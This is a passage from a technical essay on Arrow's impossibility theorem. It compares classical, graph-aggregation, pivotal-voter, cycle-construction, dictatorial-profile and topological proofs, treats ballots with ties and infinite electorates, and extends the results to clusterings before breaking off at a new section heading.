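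Fatalini and Serafin (2026), in *There can be equitable social welfare orders but no fair voting system*, ask how much of the axiom of choice is needed to prove that a rule can meet Arrow's conditions with infinitely many voters. If the voters are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, such a rule exists exactly when there is an ultrafilter that contains no single-voter set. The standard axioms of set theory without choice cannot prove that such an ultrafilter exists, even with dependent choice, a weaker form of the axiom of choice that suffices for most of mathematical analysis.

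Fatalini and Serafin compare such rules with a complete ranking of infinite sequences of utilities, one for each person or generation, which economists have also struggled to construct. The ranking should place a sequence higher if somebody gains and nobody loses, and should count two sequences as equally good if they differ only in that finitely many people have swapped places. An ultrafilter of the required kind is enough to construct such a ranking. Their new result is that the converse fails. They construct a model of set theory, with dependent choice, that has the ranking but no non-dictatorial voting rule of Arrow's kind. In this sense, escaping Arrow's theorem requires strictly more of the axiom of choice than constructing a ranking that treats generations equally.

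Economists and logicians disagree about whether such objects belong in economics. Susumu Cato wrote that another rule, which also depends on the axiom of choice, "exists, but it is invisible to us". The logician Tadeusz Litak proposes to accept results about infinite populations only if we can learn something about finite ones from them. Fishburn's rules do badly on this test. With any finite number of voters, a rule that meets Arrow's other conditions has a dictator, so the infinite case is no guide to elections with a million voters. *The non-democratic side of regular sets* (2020) is more favourable to infinite populations and accepts some use of the axiom of choice.

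Restricting the profiles to a countable list reduces the need for the axiom of choice, but the rules may still be impossible to compute. Eastaugh's example uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program ever stops and which no program can answer in all cases. Each program is assigned a profile in which voter v prefers x to y if the program stops within v steps, and otherwise prefers y to x. Each ballot is easy to compute. If the program stops after 500 steps, all voters from 500 on prefer x, so a rule without a dictator must rank x above y. If it never stops, everyone prefers y, so the rule must rank y above x. Anyone who could compute the collective ranking could therefore solve the halting problem.

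One exception arises when, in every permitted profile and for any two alternatives, either finitely many voters or all but finitely many find the first at least as good as the second. Only one ultrafilter without single-voter coalitions then remains, and it is easy to compute because society adopts the ranking that all but finitely many voters share. This works only because the restriction excludes profiles in which the even-numbered voters disagree with the odd-numbered ones.

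## Recovering Arrow's theorem when voters may be indifferent

Endriss and Grandi derive Arrow's theorem from the Dictatorship Theorem by checking the meta-properties of the conditions that define a ranking. Transitivity is contagious and implicative, and completeness is disjunctive, so there is a dictator, a voter whose edges between different alternatives always match those of the collective graph. Rankings are also reflexive, so every ballot contains all the loops. By unanimity the collective graph contains them too, so it equals the dictator's whole ballot.

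The Dictatorship Theorem concerns rules that accept any profile of graphs, while Arrow's rules accept only rankings. This difference doesn't matter if the rule satisfies IIE, because we can then extend it to all graphs. Any coalition can be the set of supporters of an edge (x,y) in some profile of rankings, so the rule's results on rankings determine all the winning coalitions for each edge between different alternatives. The extended rule uses the same winning coalitions for all graphs and includes a loop only when every voter has it. It satisfies IIE, unanimity and groundedness if the original does, and gives the same results on rankings.

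We still have to derive IIE, unanimity and groundedness from Arrow's own conditions. The derivation works if ballots have no ties, but if they have ties it fails and the proof needs another step.

### Ballots without ties

On a ballot without ties, a voter accepts exactly one of (x,y) and (y,x), so IIA and IIE are the same condition. The Pareto principle then gives unanimity and groundedness, as it did for Gibbard's and Weymark's oligarchies.

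If the collective ranking cannot contain ties either, the Dictatorship Theorem gives exactly Arrow's theorem. The two senses of dictatorship also coincide, because a voter whose ranking has no ties strictly prefers one alternative in every pair.

Other general theorems also yield Arrow's theorem most directly when preferences are strict. In *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2005) state it for strict preferences and derive it from a result about collective judgments on logically connected propositions.

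### IIA and IIE with ties

When ties are allowed, a voter can have three opinions about x and y:

| Opinion | Accepts (x,y) | Accepts (y,x) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers x | yes | no |
| Indifferent | yes | yes |
| Prefers y | no | yes |

IIA allows the collective ranking of x and y to depend on both columns, while IIE allows the decision about (y,x) to depend only on the last column, where indifference looks the same as a preference for y. Two voters can hold nine combinations of opinions about the pair, but they can form only four sets of supporters for (y,x).

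Endriss and Grandi nevertheless call Arrow's independence condition "the same as our IIE axiom" in their proof for weak orders. The rule under which voter 1 decides every pair and voter 2 breaks voter 1's ties shows the difference. It meets all of Arrow's conditions except the ban on dictators:

- It satisfies the Pareto principle, because voter 1 shares any unanimous strict preference.
- It satisfies IIA, because the result for x and y depends only on how the two voters rank x against y.
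- It is complete, because voter 2 either has a preference between the alternatives that voter 1 ties or ties them too.
- It is transitive. If x is collectively at least as good as y, and y as z, then voter 1 ranks them in that order, possibly with ties. If voter 1 strictly prefers x to z, that settles the matter. Otherwise voter 1 ties all three, and the result is voter 2's ranking, which is transitive.

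But the rule violates IIE, as two profiles show:

| Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Supporters of (y,x) | Collective ranking | Decision on (y,x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Prefers x | Voter 1 | x above y | rejects |
| Prefers y | Prefers x | Voter 1 | y above x | accepts |

Voter 1 is a dictator in Arrow's sense but not in the graph sense, because in the first profile the collective ranking differs from voter 1's ballot. The rule is therefore a counterexample to the claim that Arrow's conditions force the collective ranking to copy one voter's ballot.

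Unanimity can fail too. Suppose we break voter 1's ties by reversing voter 2's preference. The rule still satisfies Pareto and IIA and always returns a weak order. But if voter 1 is indifferent between x and y and voter 2 prefers x, both accept (x,y), yet the rule ranks y strictly above x.

Endriss and Grandi derive unanimity from Pareto and IIE together. Given a profile in which everyone accepts (x,y), they turn each tie between x and y into a strict preference for x. By Pareto, the rule accepts (x,y) in the new profile. The supporters of (x,y) are the same as before, so by IIE the rule also accepts it in the original profile. IIA does not justify this last step, because breaking the ties changes the supporters of (y,x). Groundedness still follows from Pareto when ties are allowed, since a voter who rejects (x,y) must strictly prefer y to x.

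The difference also matters for rules without a dictator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* defines majority voting so that x is collectively at least as good as y if at least as many voters accept (x,y) as accept (y,x). Suppose voters 1 and 2 prefer x and voter 3 prefers y, so that x wins. If voters 1 and 2 then become indifferent, all three voters accept (y,x) and only two accept (x,y), so y wins. That seems right, since only voter 3 still has a preference. But voters 1 and 2 are the supporters of (x,y) in both profiles, so under IIE the group would still have to find x at least as good as y.

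So with ties, majority voting violates IIE even with only two alternatives, where no cycle can arise. A theorem that assumes IIE excludes majority voting for this reason alone, whereas Arrow's theorem excludes it only because of cycles. Endriss and Grandi's result for weak orders is correct when read with IIE, but it assumes more than Arrow did and reaches a stronger conclusion.

### Closing the gap

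We can still derive the full Arrow theorem from the general argument in two steps. Suppose there are at least three alternatives and finitely many voters, and a rule satisfies Pareto and IIA and returns a weak order for every profile of weak orders.

We first consider only profiles without ties, but allow ties in the collective ranking. The Dictatorship Theorem as stated does not cover this case, because it concerns a property that the ballots and the result share. Its proof still applies, because for rankings it can use only profiles without ties and requires only that the result be transitive and complete. IIA and IIE coincide on these profiles, and Pareto gives unanimity and groundedness as before.

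The winning coalitions therefore form an ultrafilter, so there is a voter d such that, in every profile without ties, the rule accepts (x,y) exactly when d ranks x above y. When d ranks x above y, the rule also rejects (y,x), so x is strictly above y in the collective ranking. The collective ranking therefore has no ties on these profiles, although we allowed them.

Second, field expansion from the classical proof extends d's power to ballots with ties. Take any profile in which d strictly prefers x to y, and move only a third alternative z, so that d ranks it between x and y and everyone else ranks it above both. No voter is now indifferent between x and z, so some profile without any ties has the same preferences over x and z. Since d prevails there, x is strictly above z here too, by IIA. By Pareto, z is strictly above y, so x is strictly above y by transitivity. By IIA, the same holds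 in the original profile. Voter d is therefore a dictator in Arrow's sense.

The second step uses neither IIE nor unanimity for ballots with ties. It also does not determine the social ranking of pairs that d ties, nor should it, because Arrow's conditions allow other voters to influence that ranking.

*Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* follows a similar route. It contains a short proof that the collective ranking cannot tie two alternatives that no voter ties. Suppose it did, for alternatives x and y, when the members of a coalition C prefer x and everyone else prefers y. Consider two profiles with the same opinions about x and y:

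| Profile | Members of C | Everyone else | Collective result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | x > y > z | y > z > x | x level with y, y above z, so x above z |
| Second | x > z > y | z > y > x | x level with y, z above y, so z above x |

In both profiles, exactly the members of C prefer x to z, so IIA requires the same result for x and z, but the results differ. This lemma lets us apply the Dictatorship Theorem directly to ballots without ties instead of repeating its proof. The last step in that paper is also the one above, in which a voter who prevails alone against all others on one pair is shown to be a dictator, and a third alternative extends this to ballots with ties.

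### When the dictator is indifferent

Arrow supposed that a dictator who is indifferent between two alternatives would leave the choice to some or all of the other voters. In *Complete Characterization of Functions Satisfying the Conditions of Arrow's Theorem*, Mossel and Tamuz (2009) work out exactly which ways of doing this satisfy his conditions.

When voters may be indifferent, a rule must have a dictator to meet Arrow's other conditions, but having one is not enough. In one example, voter 1 is the dictator, and a pair that both voters tie stays tied. If voter 1 ties a pair and voter 2 does not, the rule puts x above y, y above z, or z above x, depending on the pair. This rule satisfies Pareto and IIA, but it produces a cycle when voter 1 ties all three alternatives and voter 2 ties none.

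The rules that satisfy Arrow's conditions resemble a chain of command. Mossel and Tamuz describe a company that ranks x, y, z and w. The chief executive decides first. If she is indifferent between x and y, a subordinate decides, and if he is indifferent too, x is ranked above y. If she is indifferent between z and w, the other employees vote by majority. Such a rule can meet Arrow's conditions, provided that it also specifies how x and y compare with z and w when she is indifferent among all four, for instance by always ranking x and y above z and w.

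The company treats the two pairs differently, which the Neutrality Lemma rules out when no voter has ties. But the chief executive cannot delegate the three pairs from x, y and z to three different people, because if she tied all three alternatives, one delegate could put x above y, another y above z, and the third z above x, forming a cycle.

Mossel and Tamuz also give formulas for the number of rules. With two voters and three alternatives, there are two ways to choose the dictator. The other voter's opinions, or a fixed order, then settle the dictator's ties in one of 183 ways:

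- Six always use the same order without ties.
- 150 fix one alternative above or below the other two. There are six ways to do this, and for each there are 25 ways to settle the remaining pair.
- One leaves everything tied.
- 26 follow the other voter's ranking or its reverse, with one of the 13 weak orders as a final tie-breaker.

That makes 366 rules, only two of which always copy the dictator's ballot. With three voters, the formulas give 356,475 rules.

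Most of these violate unanimity. In the company, if everyone is indifferent between x and y, everyone accepts (y,x), but the rule still puts x strictly above y. Eisermann shows that if we require unanimity for edges along with Pareto and IIA, the only rules left are lexicographic dictatorships, which use an ordered list of voters. The first voter on the list decides, the second breaks the first one's ties, the third breaks any remaining ties, and so on. The list need not include all voters, and if everyone on it is indifferent, the result is a tie.

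With unanimity, ties even make neutrality easier to prove. If every voter ties b and c, then everyone accepts both (b,c) and (c,b), so the collective ranking also ties them. By transitivity, the collective ranking then orders a and c the same way as a and b, and so does each voter's ranking. By IIA, the rule therefore treats the pairs (a,b) and (a,c) alike in every profile.

If we also adopt Weymark's stronger Pareto principle, which ranks x strictly above y whenever somebody prefers x and nobody prefers y, then the list must include every voter. Otherwise, a missing voter's preference could be ignored when all the others are indifferent. With n voters, this leaves n! rules, one for each order of the voters.

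The table gives the number of three-alternative rules that always return a weak order. "Strong Pareto" means Weymark's principle, which includes unanimity.

| Conditions | Two voters | Three voters |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto and IIA | 366 | 356,475 |
| Pareto, IIA and unanimity | 4 | 15 |
| Strong Pareto and IIA | 2 | 6 |
| Pareto and IIE | 2 | 3 |

No rule belongs to both of the last two rows. Under IIE, if the dictator is indifferent between two alternatives, the rule must rank them as tied. But strong Pareto requires the rule to break that tie if another voter prefers one of the alternatives and nobody prefers the other.

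## How the general proof compares with the classical one and with newer proofs

The general proof takes the classical argument apart and reassembles it. The steps match as follows:

| Step of the classical proof | What it uses | Meta-property in the general proof | Result for winning coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field expansion: power spreads from one pair to all pairs | transitivity | contagiousness | every edge has the same list |
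| Field expansion: the group prevails whatever outsiders prefer | transitivity | implicativeness | a winning coalition still wins when others join |
| Group contraction | transitivity | implicativeness | the overlap of two winning coalitions wins |
| Group contraction | completeness | disjunctiveness | every coalition or its complement wins |
| Repeated contraction down to one voter | finitely many voters | none | one voter wins alone |

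Classical field expansion combines two steps in one profile, and the general proof separates them. The same is true of group contraction. To shrink a winning coalition, Endriss and Grandi first apply completeness to a simple profile in which one part of the coalition disagrees with all the other voters about a single pair of alternatives. They then apply transitivity to the profile for overlapping coalitions. If we rename the alternatives, this second profile is the cyclic profile to which the classical contraction applies both completeness and transitivity.

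This separation shows how much of each property the theorem needs. In the classical proof, transitivity appears to play the same role in every step. In the general proof, only contagiousness requires transitivity for every three alternatives, and completeness is needed for only one pair. Without completeness, the general proof still yields an oligarchy, whereas the classical contraction stops at some group. Weymark needed a further profile to describe that group's power. The general proof also makes neutrality a separate lemma, while field expansion leaves it implicit.

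Both proofs use the assumption of finitely many voters only at the end. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) describes a version by Grandi and Endriss that keeps this assumption entirely separate. They wrote Arrow's conditions as axioms in first-order logic, so the theorem becomes the statement that these axioms have no finite model.

The richness conditions are one drawback of the general proof. Anyone who applies it must find sample graphs, including five for implicativeness and two for disjunctiveness, and each graph must have all the required properties at once. Some combinations of properties fail these conditions, although Endriss and Grandi write that every combination of the twelve properties they list trivially meets them. For example, if we require transitivity, completeness and symmetry, which means that every edge also runs in the opposite direction, only the graph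 with all edges qualifies. Majority voting preserves this combination, because all voters must submit the same graph, and it has no dictator. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since the combined property fails the richness conditions, but checking the three properties separately would wrongly suggest that the theorem applies.

The general proof also assumes the stricter independence axiom and needs an extra step for ballots with ties. The classical proof avoids both.

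### Is the general proof simpler?

Endriss and Grandi call their proof "arguably simpler than a direct proof of Arrow's Theorem" because the meta-properties make explicit exactly what each step needs, which transitivity and completeness partly hide.

We can test this claim by counting the kinds of profile in each proof. The classical proof uses three: two for field expansion and one for contraction. For rankings, the general proof uses four: two that pass a winning coalition from edge to edge, one for overlaps and one for complements. The last two are easier to follow than contraction, where readers can overlook the role of completeness. But ballots with ties require a fifth profile, taken from field expansion, so someone who wants only Arrow's theorem must learn three new definitions and part of the classical proof. The claim is more convincing for rankings without ties, and most convincing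 for readers who want the result for several kinds of relation, because the same few profiles work for all of them.

Endriss and Grandi qualify the claim in a footnote. They are comparing their proof with those that use ultrafilters, a refinement of Arrow's decisive groups. They concede that some readers will find proofs that rely on the specific structure of preferences more accessible, and cite one by the economist John Geanakoplos. Because such proofs rely on that structure, they do not extend to problems such as collective judgments on logically connected propositions.

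### A voter who moves an alternative from last to first

In 1980, Salvador Barberà replaced the decisive voter in Arrow's proof with a pivotal one, who in some profile can reverse the collective order of two alternatives by changing only their own ballot. A pivotal voter is easier to find than a decisive one but harder to prove a dictator. Geanakoplos (2005), in *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, simplifies both steps by looking for a voter who can lift an alternative from the bottom of the collective ranking to the top.

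He begins with the lemma that if every voter ranks an alternative b strictly first or strictly last, society must also rank b strictly first or last, even if half the voters put it first and half last. Suppose instead that society ranks some a at least as high as b, and b at least as high as some c. Let every voter move c above a. Because b is at one end of every ballot, they can do this without changing how they rank a or c against b. By IIA, society still ranks a at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c, so by transitivity it ranks a at least as high as c. But every voter now prefers c to a, which contradicts the Pareto principle.

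Now start with a profile in which everyone ranks b last, and let the voters move b to first place one at a time. Society ranks b last at the beginning and first at the end. By the lemma, b never stops in between, so some voter's move takes it from last to first. Suppose there are five voters and this is voter 3:

| Profile | Voters 1 and 2 | Voter 3 | Voters 4 and 5 | Collective ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
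| Before voter 3's move | b first | b last | b last | b last |
| After voter 3's move | b first | b first | b last | b first |
| Test | b first | a > b > c | b last | a above b, b above c |

In the test profile, the other voters may rank a and c as they like. Every voter ranks a against b as they did before voter 3's move, so society puts a above b. Every voter ranks b against c as they did after the move, so society puts b above c. By transitivity, society puts a above c. So voter 3 dictates the order of any two alternatives other than b.

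For a pair a and b, we repeat the sequence with a third alternative c in place of b. This produces a voter who dictates the order of a and b. That voter must be voter 3, because voter 3's move alone reversed society's order of a and b in the original sequence.

Ties cause no trouble here because every comparison that the proof carries from one profile to another involves b, and no voter ties b with anything. We can also use the proof to find the dictator by letting the voters raise b one by one and seeing whose move changes the outcome. It will be the same person whichever alternative they raise and in whatever order they move.

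Geanakoplos's argument does not extend to incomplete relations. Its first step, the lemma, assumes that for any alternative that is neither first nor last, there is another at least as good and another no better. If the collective graph keeps only the edges that all voters share, and one voter ranks b first while another ranks it last, then b is not comparable with any other alternative and the lemma fails. The general proof still gives an oligarchy in this case.

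Geanakoplos's third proof is closer to Endriss and Grandi's. It first proves neutrality, meaning that society decides all pairs in the same way as long as no voter is indifferent between the two. He considers this lemma equivalent to the one about first and last places. If voters move a above b one by one, some voter's move reverses society's order, and by neutrality the same voter is pivotal for every other pair when voters move in the same order. To show that this voter dictates the order of x and y, the proof has the voters who moved earlier rank a third alternative first, those who come later rank it last, and the pivotal voter rank it between x and y.

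Geanakoplos's three proofs take up five journal pages. In *Social Choice Theory in HOL*, Nipkow checks two of them with the Isabelle program and discusses gaps in the literature. According to *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning*, these computer proofs take roughly 300 to 350 lines each. Nipkow worked from an earlier draft and had to spell out a link between the pivotal voter and the dictator that Geanakoplos had only hinted at there.

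### Building the cycle directly

Geanakoplos's first proof, like the classical one, assumes that the rule always returns a ranking and proves that it has a dictator. D'Antoni (2024), in *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, instead starts with any rule without a dictator and constructs a profile for which the rule produces a cycle, as Condorcet did for majority voting. He assumes that ballots have no ties.

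D'Antoni writes each ballot as three digits, which record whether the voter prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. The ballot x > y > z becomes 110. The two cycles are 111 and 000. A profile is a table with a row for each voter, and IIA means that society decides each column separately. The rule therefore fails if it accepts three columns that can be placed side by side with no row equal to 111 or 000.

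Neutrality again reduces the rule to one list of winning coalitions, with exactly one from each complementary pair. This leaves 8 rules for three voters, 128 for four, 32,768 for five and more than two billion for six. For three voters, D'Antoni checks all eight and finds a cycle for each of the five without a dictator.

For any number of voters, he takes a winning coalition C that contains no smaller winning coalition. There are two cases:

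- C is a single voter. This voter is not a dictator, so some winning coalition D leaves him or her out. The voter submits z > x > y, the members of D submit y > z > x, and everyone else submits z > y > x. Only C prefers x to y, only D prefers y to z, and everyone prefers z to x. All three preferences win, which makes a cycle.
- C has several members. We split it into parts A and B, which both lose on their own. A submits x > y > z, B submits z > x > y, and everyone else submits y > z > x. C prefers x to y, everyone except B prefers y to z, and everyone except A prefers z to x. Since A and B lose, their complements win, and we have a cycle.

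For a coalition with several members, D'Antoni uses the same ballots as the classical group contraction proof. The classical proof assumes that the outcome is a ranking and concludes that one of the coalition's two parts, A or B, is decisive. D'Antoni chooses a coalition for which neither part is decisive, and the outcome is then a cycle.

The proof also shows how to construct ballots that produce a cycle. If seven voters decide by majority, voters 4 to 7 form a smallest winning coalition, and we can split off voter 7. Voters 1 to 3 submit y > z > x, voters 4 to 6 submit z > x > y, and voter 7 submits x > y > z. Then x beats y by 4 to 3, y beats z by 4 to 3, and z beats x by 6 to 1. D'Antoni also offers an arithmetical shortcut for choosing the split, but it works only if the coalition includes the last voter on the list. With four voters and a coalition of voters 2 and 3, for example, the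 shortcut gives voter 3 the ballot 111, which is a cycle.

In *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, Ori Livson and Mikhail Prokopenko add a third value for indifference, so that the construction covers ballots with ties. They also prove the stronger result that if a rule satisfies unrestricted domain, Pareto and IIA and has no dictator, then some profile produces a cycle through all the alternatives.

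The table shows the difference for majority voting with four alternatives. Both columns extend Condorcet's profile by an alternative w:

| Voter | Cycle of three | Cycle of four |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | w > x > y > z | x > y > w > z |
| 2 | w > y > z > x | y > w > z > x |
| 3 | w > z > x > y | z > x > w > y |

In the left column, w beats everything, so the group can choose w and ignore the cycle below it. In the right column, x beats y, y beats w, w beats z, and z beats x, so every alternative loses to another. Livson and Prokopenko build such profiles by copying the voters' opinions on the original three pairs to all other pairs.

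They argue that a cycle through all alternatives leaves no ranking information, not even a first place. This is right when every preference in the cycle is strict, but their definition requires only one strict preference and allows ties elsewhere. Sen's Pareto-extension rule satisfies every condition of their theorem, and its strict preferences never form a cycle, so some alternative is always unbeaten.

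### Dictatorial profiles

In *Dictatorial profiles* (October 2026), Bonifacio treats dictatorship as a property of single profiles. He calls a profile dictatorial for a rule if the collective ranking equals some voter's ranking and no voter with a different ranking can change the collective ranking by changing only their own ballot. His proof assumes that there are no ties on the ballots or in the collective ranking.

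With finitely many voters and at least three alternatives, a rule is a dictatorship exactly when all its profiles are dictatorial. The proof of this lemma uses neither Pareto nor IIA. Suppose all profiles are dictatorial, and choose one in which the fewest voters share the collective ranking, P. Suppose at least two voters share it. Let all the others switch, one at a time, to some other ranking Q. None of them can change the outcome, so it remains P. Now let one of P's supporters switch to a third ranking R. The outcome must be somebody's ranking, so it is P, Q or R. If it were Q, this voter could not change it by switching back to P, yet switching back does restore P. So the outcome is P or R, but each now has fewer supporters than P had at the start, which contradicts the choice of a profile with the fewest. Hence only one voter shared the collective ranking, and similar replacements show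 that this voter is a dictator.

The lemma needs three different rankings, but two alternatives allow only two. If three voters choose between two alternatives by majority, every profile is dictatorial, because the majority's ranking prevails and a lone dissenter cannot change it, but no voter is a dictator across all profiles.

The other half of the proof shows that if a rule satisfies IIA and has a profile that is not dictatorial, it violates Pareto. Bonifacio first shows that some profile gives a collective ranking that no voter submitted. Suppose this ranking is x > y > z. Every voter then reverses x and y, or y and z, or both. For each voter, we cut the ranking x > y > z between the neighbours that the voter reverses and put the pieces in the opposite order:

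| Old ballot | Pieces of x > y > z | New ballot |
|---|---|---|
| x > z > y | x > y and z | z > x > y |
| y > x > z | x and y > z | y > z > x |
| z > y > x | x, y and z | z > y > x |

The two remaining possible ballots, y > z > x and z > x > y, stay as they are. No voter has changed their ranking of x against y or of y against z, so by IIA society still ranks x above y and y above z, and therefore x above z. But every new ballot has z above x, so society's ranking violates Pareto.

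This construction relies on strict preferences, because without ties the comparisons between neighbours determine the whole ranking. Ties would also allow a rule with a dictator to have profiles that are not dictatorial. Suppose voter 1 decides and voter 2 breaks voter 1's ties, so voter 1 is a dictator in Arrow's sense. If voter 1 ties x and y above z, and voter 2 submits z > x > y, the collective ranking is x > y > z. This matches no voter's ballot, so the profile is not dictatorial.

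Bonifacio's division of the proof also shows where it needs a finite number of voters. With finitely many alternatives, IIA and Pareto make every profile dictatorial even if there are infinitely many voters. Only the lemma that turns this into a single dictator for all profiles requires finitely many voters.

### Rankings as triangles

Yuliy Baryshnikov proved Arrow's theorem in 1993 with algebraic topology, which uses algebra to study shapes. *A Combinatorial Topology Approach to Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Rajsbaum and Raventós-Pujol, 2024; journal version March 2026) replaces his methods with elementary counting.

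For three alternatives and rankings without ties, we draw a point for each of the six statements of the form "A above B", and a triangle for each ranking, joining the three statements that make it up. Two triangles share a side if their rankings differ only in the order of two neighbours. The six triangles form a closed band, like a paper ring. The three points around one rim are the statements "A above B", "B above C" and "C above A", which form a cycle, and the points around the other rim form the reverse cycle. No triangle fills either opening, because cycles are not rankings.

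For two voters, we draw 12 points, one for each combination of their opinions on a pair of alternatives, and 36 triangles, one for each profile. A rule that satisfies IIA sends each point to a point of the first drawing. Since the rule must return a ranking for every profile, it sends triangles to triangles and never covers an opening.

The triangles of 12 profiles form another closed band. The voters agree at the points along one rim and disagree at those along the other. By the Pareto principle, the rule wraps the rim of agreement exactly once around the band of collective rankings. The rim of disagreement must then also go around once, in the same direction, because the rule cannot pull the band across an opening. Rajsbaum and Raventós-Pujol prove this with the index lemma, a result about how often a closed curve winds around a point. There are only two ways to wrap the rim of disagreement.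 In one, society follows voter 1 on every pair, and in the other it follows voter 2.

Six of the 12 profiles are enough, the same six that form the circle in the proof of the Neutrality Lemma, with voter 1 as the coalition and voter 2 as everyone else. Voter 1 therefore prevails on all six comparisons or on none, and if on none, voter 2 prevails on all six.

The geometric proof identifies more precisely than the others which profiles the theorem depends on. Exchanging the voters' roles gives another such circle, and either one forces a dictator. A restricted domain that still contains every combination of opinions on each pair can therefore avoid a dictator only if it leaves out at least one profile from each circle. Suppose we exclude two profiles, one in which voter 1 submits B > A > C and voter 2 submits A > C > B, and one in which voter 1 submits A > B > C and voter 2 submits B > C >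 A. Let voter 1 decide between A and B, and let C rank above A unless both voters prefer A to C, and above B unless both prefer B to C. This rule satisfies Pareto and IIA, has no dictator, and returns a ranking in all 34 remaining profiles. Not every choice of two profiles works, and Rajsbaum and Raventós-Pujol determine which exclusions do.

Their result refutes a conjecture by Baryshnikov and others that a restricted domain allows a rule without a dictator exactly when its shape can shrink to a point. In one counterexample, A and B are right-wing parties, C is a left-wing party, and no voter ranks C between the other two. A rule can then let voter 1 decide between A and B and voter 2 decide whether C comes first or last, although the shape cannot shrink to a point. No other feature of the shape determines whether a rule without a dictator exists. If the second excluded profile in the earlier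 example is replaced by the one in which voter 1 submits B > A > C and voter 2 submits B > C > A, the remaining profiles form the same shape as before, but every rule that satisfies Pareto and IIA has a dictator.

These drawings cover only two voters and three alternatives. Rajsbaum and Raventós-Pujol extend the theorem to more alternatives in one step, but they add voters one at a time. Suppose the theorem holds for one voter fewer, and let the last voter copy voter 1's ballot. This gives a rule for the smaller electorate, so it has a dictator. If the dictator is not voter 1, that voter also dictates the original rule. If it is voter 1, let the last voter copy voter 2 instead. If the dictator is now voter 2, the last voter dictates the original rule, and if it is anyone else, that person does. A single step from two voters to any number would also cover infinitely many voters, for whom the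 theorem is false.

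## The same theorem for clusterings, partial rankings and other relations

The general proof uses transitivity and completeness only through the three meta-properties, so other properties that have them lead to the same conclusions. Endriss and Grandi check twelve common properties of graphs:

| Property | What it requires | Contagious | Implicative | Disjunctive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | every vertex has a loop | no | no | no |
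| Irreflexivity | no vertex has a loop | no | no | no |
| Symmetry | every edge also runs in the opposite direction | no | no | no |
| Antisymmetry | no two different vertices have edges in both directions | no | no | no |
| Right Euclidean | if x has edges to y and z, then y has an edge to z | yes | yes | no |
| Left Euclidean | if x and z have edges to y, then z has an edge to x | yes | yes | no |
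| Transitivity | edges from x to y and y to z imply one from x to z | yes | yes | no |
| Negative transitivity | if x has an edge to y, every z has an edge from x or to y | yes | no | yes |
| Connectedness | if x has edges to y and z, an edge joins y and z | yes | yes | yes |
| Completeness | an edge joins any two different vertices | no | no | yes |
| Nontriviality | there is at least one edge | no | no | yes |
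| Seriality | every vertex has an outgoing edge | no | no | yes |

To find an impossibility in the table, we take the rows for the properties of the graphs we want to combine. If each of the first two columns has a "yes" in at least one of these rows, every rule that satisfies IIE, unanimity and groundedness and preserves the properties is an oligarchy. If all three columns do, every such rule is a dictatorship. For rankings, transitivity has a "yes" in the first two columns and completeness in the third. Endriss and Grandi also mention the combination of the right Euclidean property and seriality, which leaves only dictatorships. If there were two oligarchs, one could give x a single edge, to y, and the other a single edge, to z, so the collective graph would have no edge from x, which violates seriality.

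When the answer is "no", a good rule is not guaranteed but sometimes exists. Majority voting preserves each of the first four properties. Negative transitivity is not implicative, and the rule that accepts every edge with at least one supporter preserves it. Any voter who has (x,y) also has (x,z) or (z,y), which the rule then accepts. This rule lets each voter add an edge, rather than block one as members of an oligarchy can.

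The chosen rows must also meet the richness conditions together, and several of the cases below need some care on this point.

### Clusterings

A clustering divides a set of items into groups, such as patients with similar symptoms. Different algorithms often divide the same data differently, and finding a compromise between their results is called consensus clustering. The "voters" can also be attributes instead of algorithms. Dimitrov, Marchant and Mishra (2010), in *Separability and Aggregation of Equivalence Relations*, describe a city planner who groups households by employment, by religion and by family, and then needs to combine these into a single grouping.

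If we draw an edge between any two items in the same cluster, a clustering becomes an equivalence relation, which is a reflexive, symmetric and transitive graph. Any reflexive graph with the right Euclidean property is an equivalence relation. The right Euclidean property expresses Euclid's principle that things equal to the same thing are equal to one another.

Deciding each pair of items by majority can fail here too. The notation 12|3 means the clustering that puts items 1 and 2 together and item 3 apart. If three algorithms return 12|3, 1|23 and 123, a majority links 1 with 2 and 2 with 3, but only the third algorithm links 1 with 3, so the result is not a clustering.

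In 1975, Boris Mirkin first used axioms to study how to combine several clusterings into one. In *Aggregation of equivalence relations* (1986), Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein showed that the only rules satisfying independence and unanimity are what they call conjunctive aggregators. Such a rule is an oligarchy, because it puts two items together exactly when every attribute in a fixed group does.

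Endriss and Grandi derive the result from the Oligarchy Theorem, since transitivity fills the first two columns. They say that the richness conditions still hold, but one of them does not. Implicativeness requires a graph that contains the first and third edges without the second, and in a clustering any two links among three items force the third. The theorem survives because a different profile shows that a winning coalition C still wins when it grows to a larger coalition D:

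| Voters | Clustering | Links 1 and 2 | Links 2 and 3 | Links 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In C | 123 | yes | yes | yes |
| In D but not in C | 13\|2 | no | no | yes |
| Outside D | 1\|2\|3 | no | no | no |

The rule links 1 with 2 and 2 with 3 because C wins, so it must link 1 with 3. Exactly the members of D support that link, so D wins too.

Dimitrov and colleagues also study rules that respect every link, not only the shared ones. If one attribute gives 12|3 and another gives 13|2, such a rule returns 123. This violates groundedness, because the rule puts items 2 and 3 together although no attribute does. It also violates independence, because the rule would keep 2 and 3 apart if every attribute still separated them but there were no links through item 1.

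They also replace independence with a condition they call conjunctive separability. Given two profiles of clusterings, we can combine them first, linking two items for an attribute only if both profiles do, and then apply the rule. Or we can apply the rule to each profile and combine the two results in the same way. Conjunctive separability requires both methods to give the same result. If the rule must also return any clustering on which all attributes agree, then again only oligarchies are possible, even for two items, where independence does not restrict the rule.

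Whether an oligarchy is a bad outcome depends on what the graph represents. An equivalence relation can also describe what a person knows, with an edge between any two possible states of the world that the person cannot tell apart. If we keep only the edges that all members of a group share, two states remain linked only if nobody can tell them apart. Endriss and Grandi point out that this gives the group's distributed knowledge, meaning what its members could work out by pooling their information. An oligarchy of all members is then a sensible rule, without the drawbacks of a committee in which every member has a veto.

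### Excluding the clustering without links

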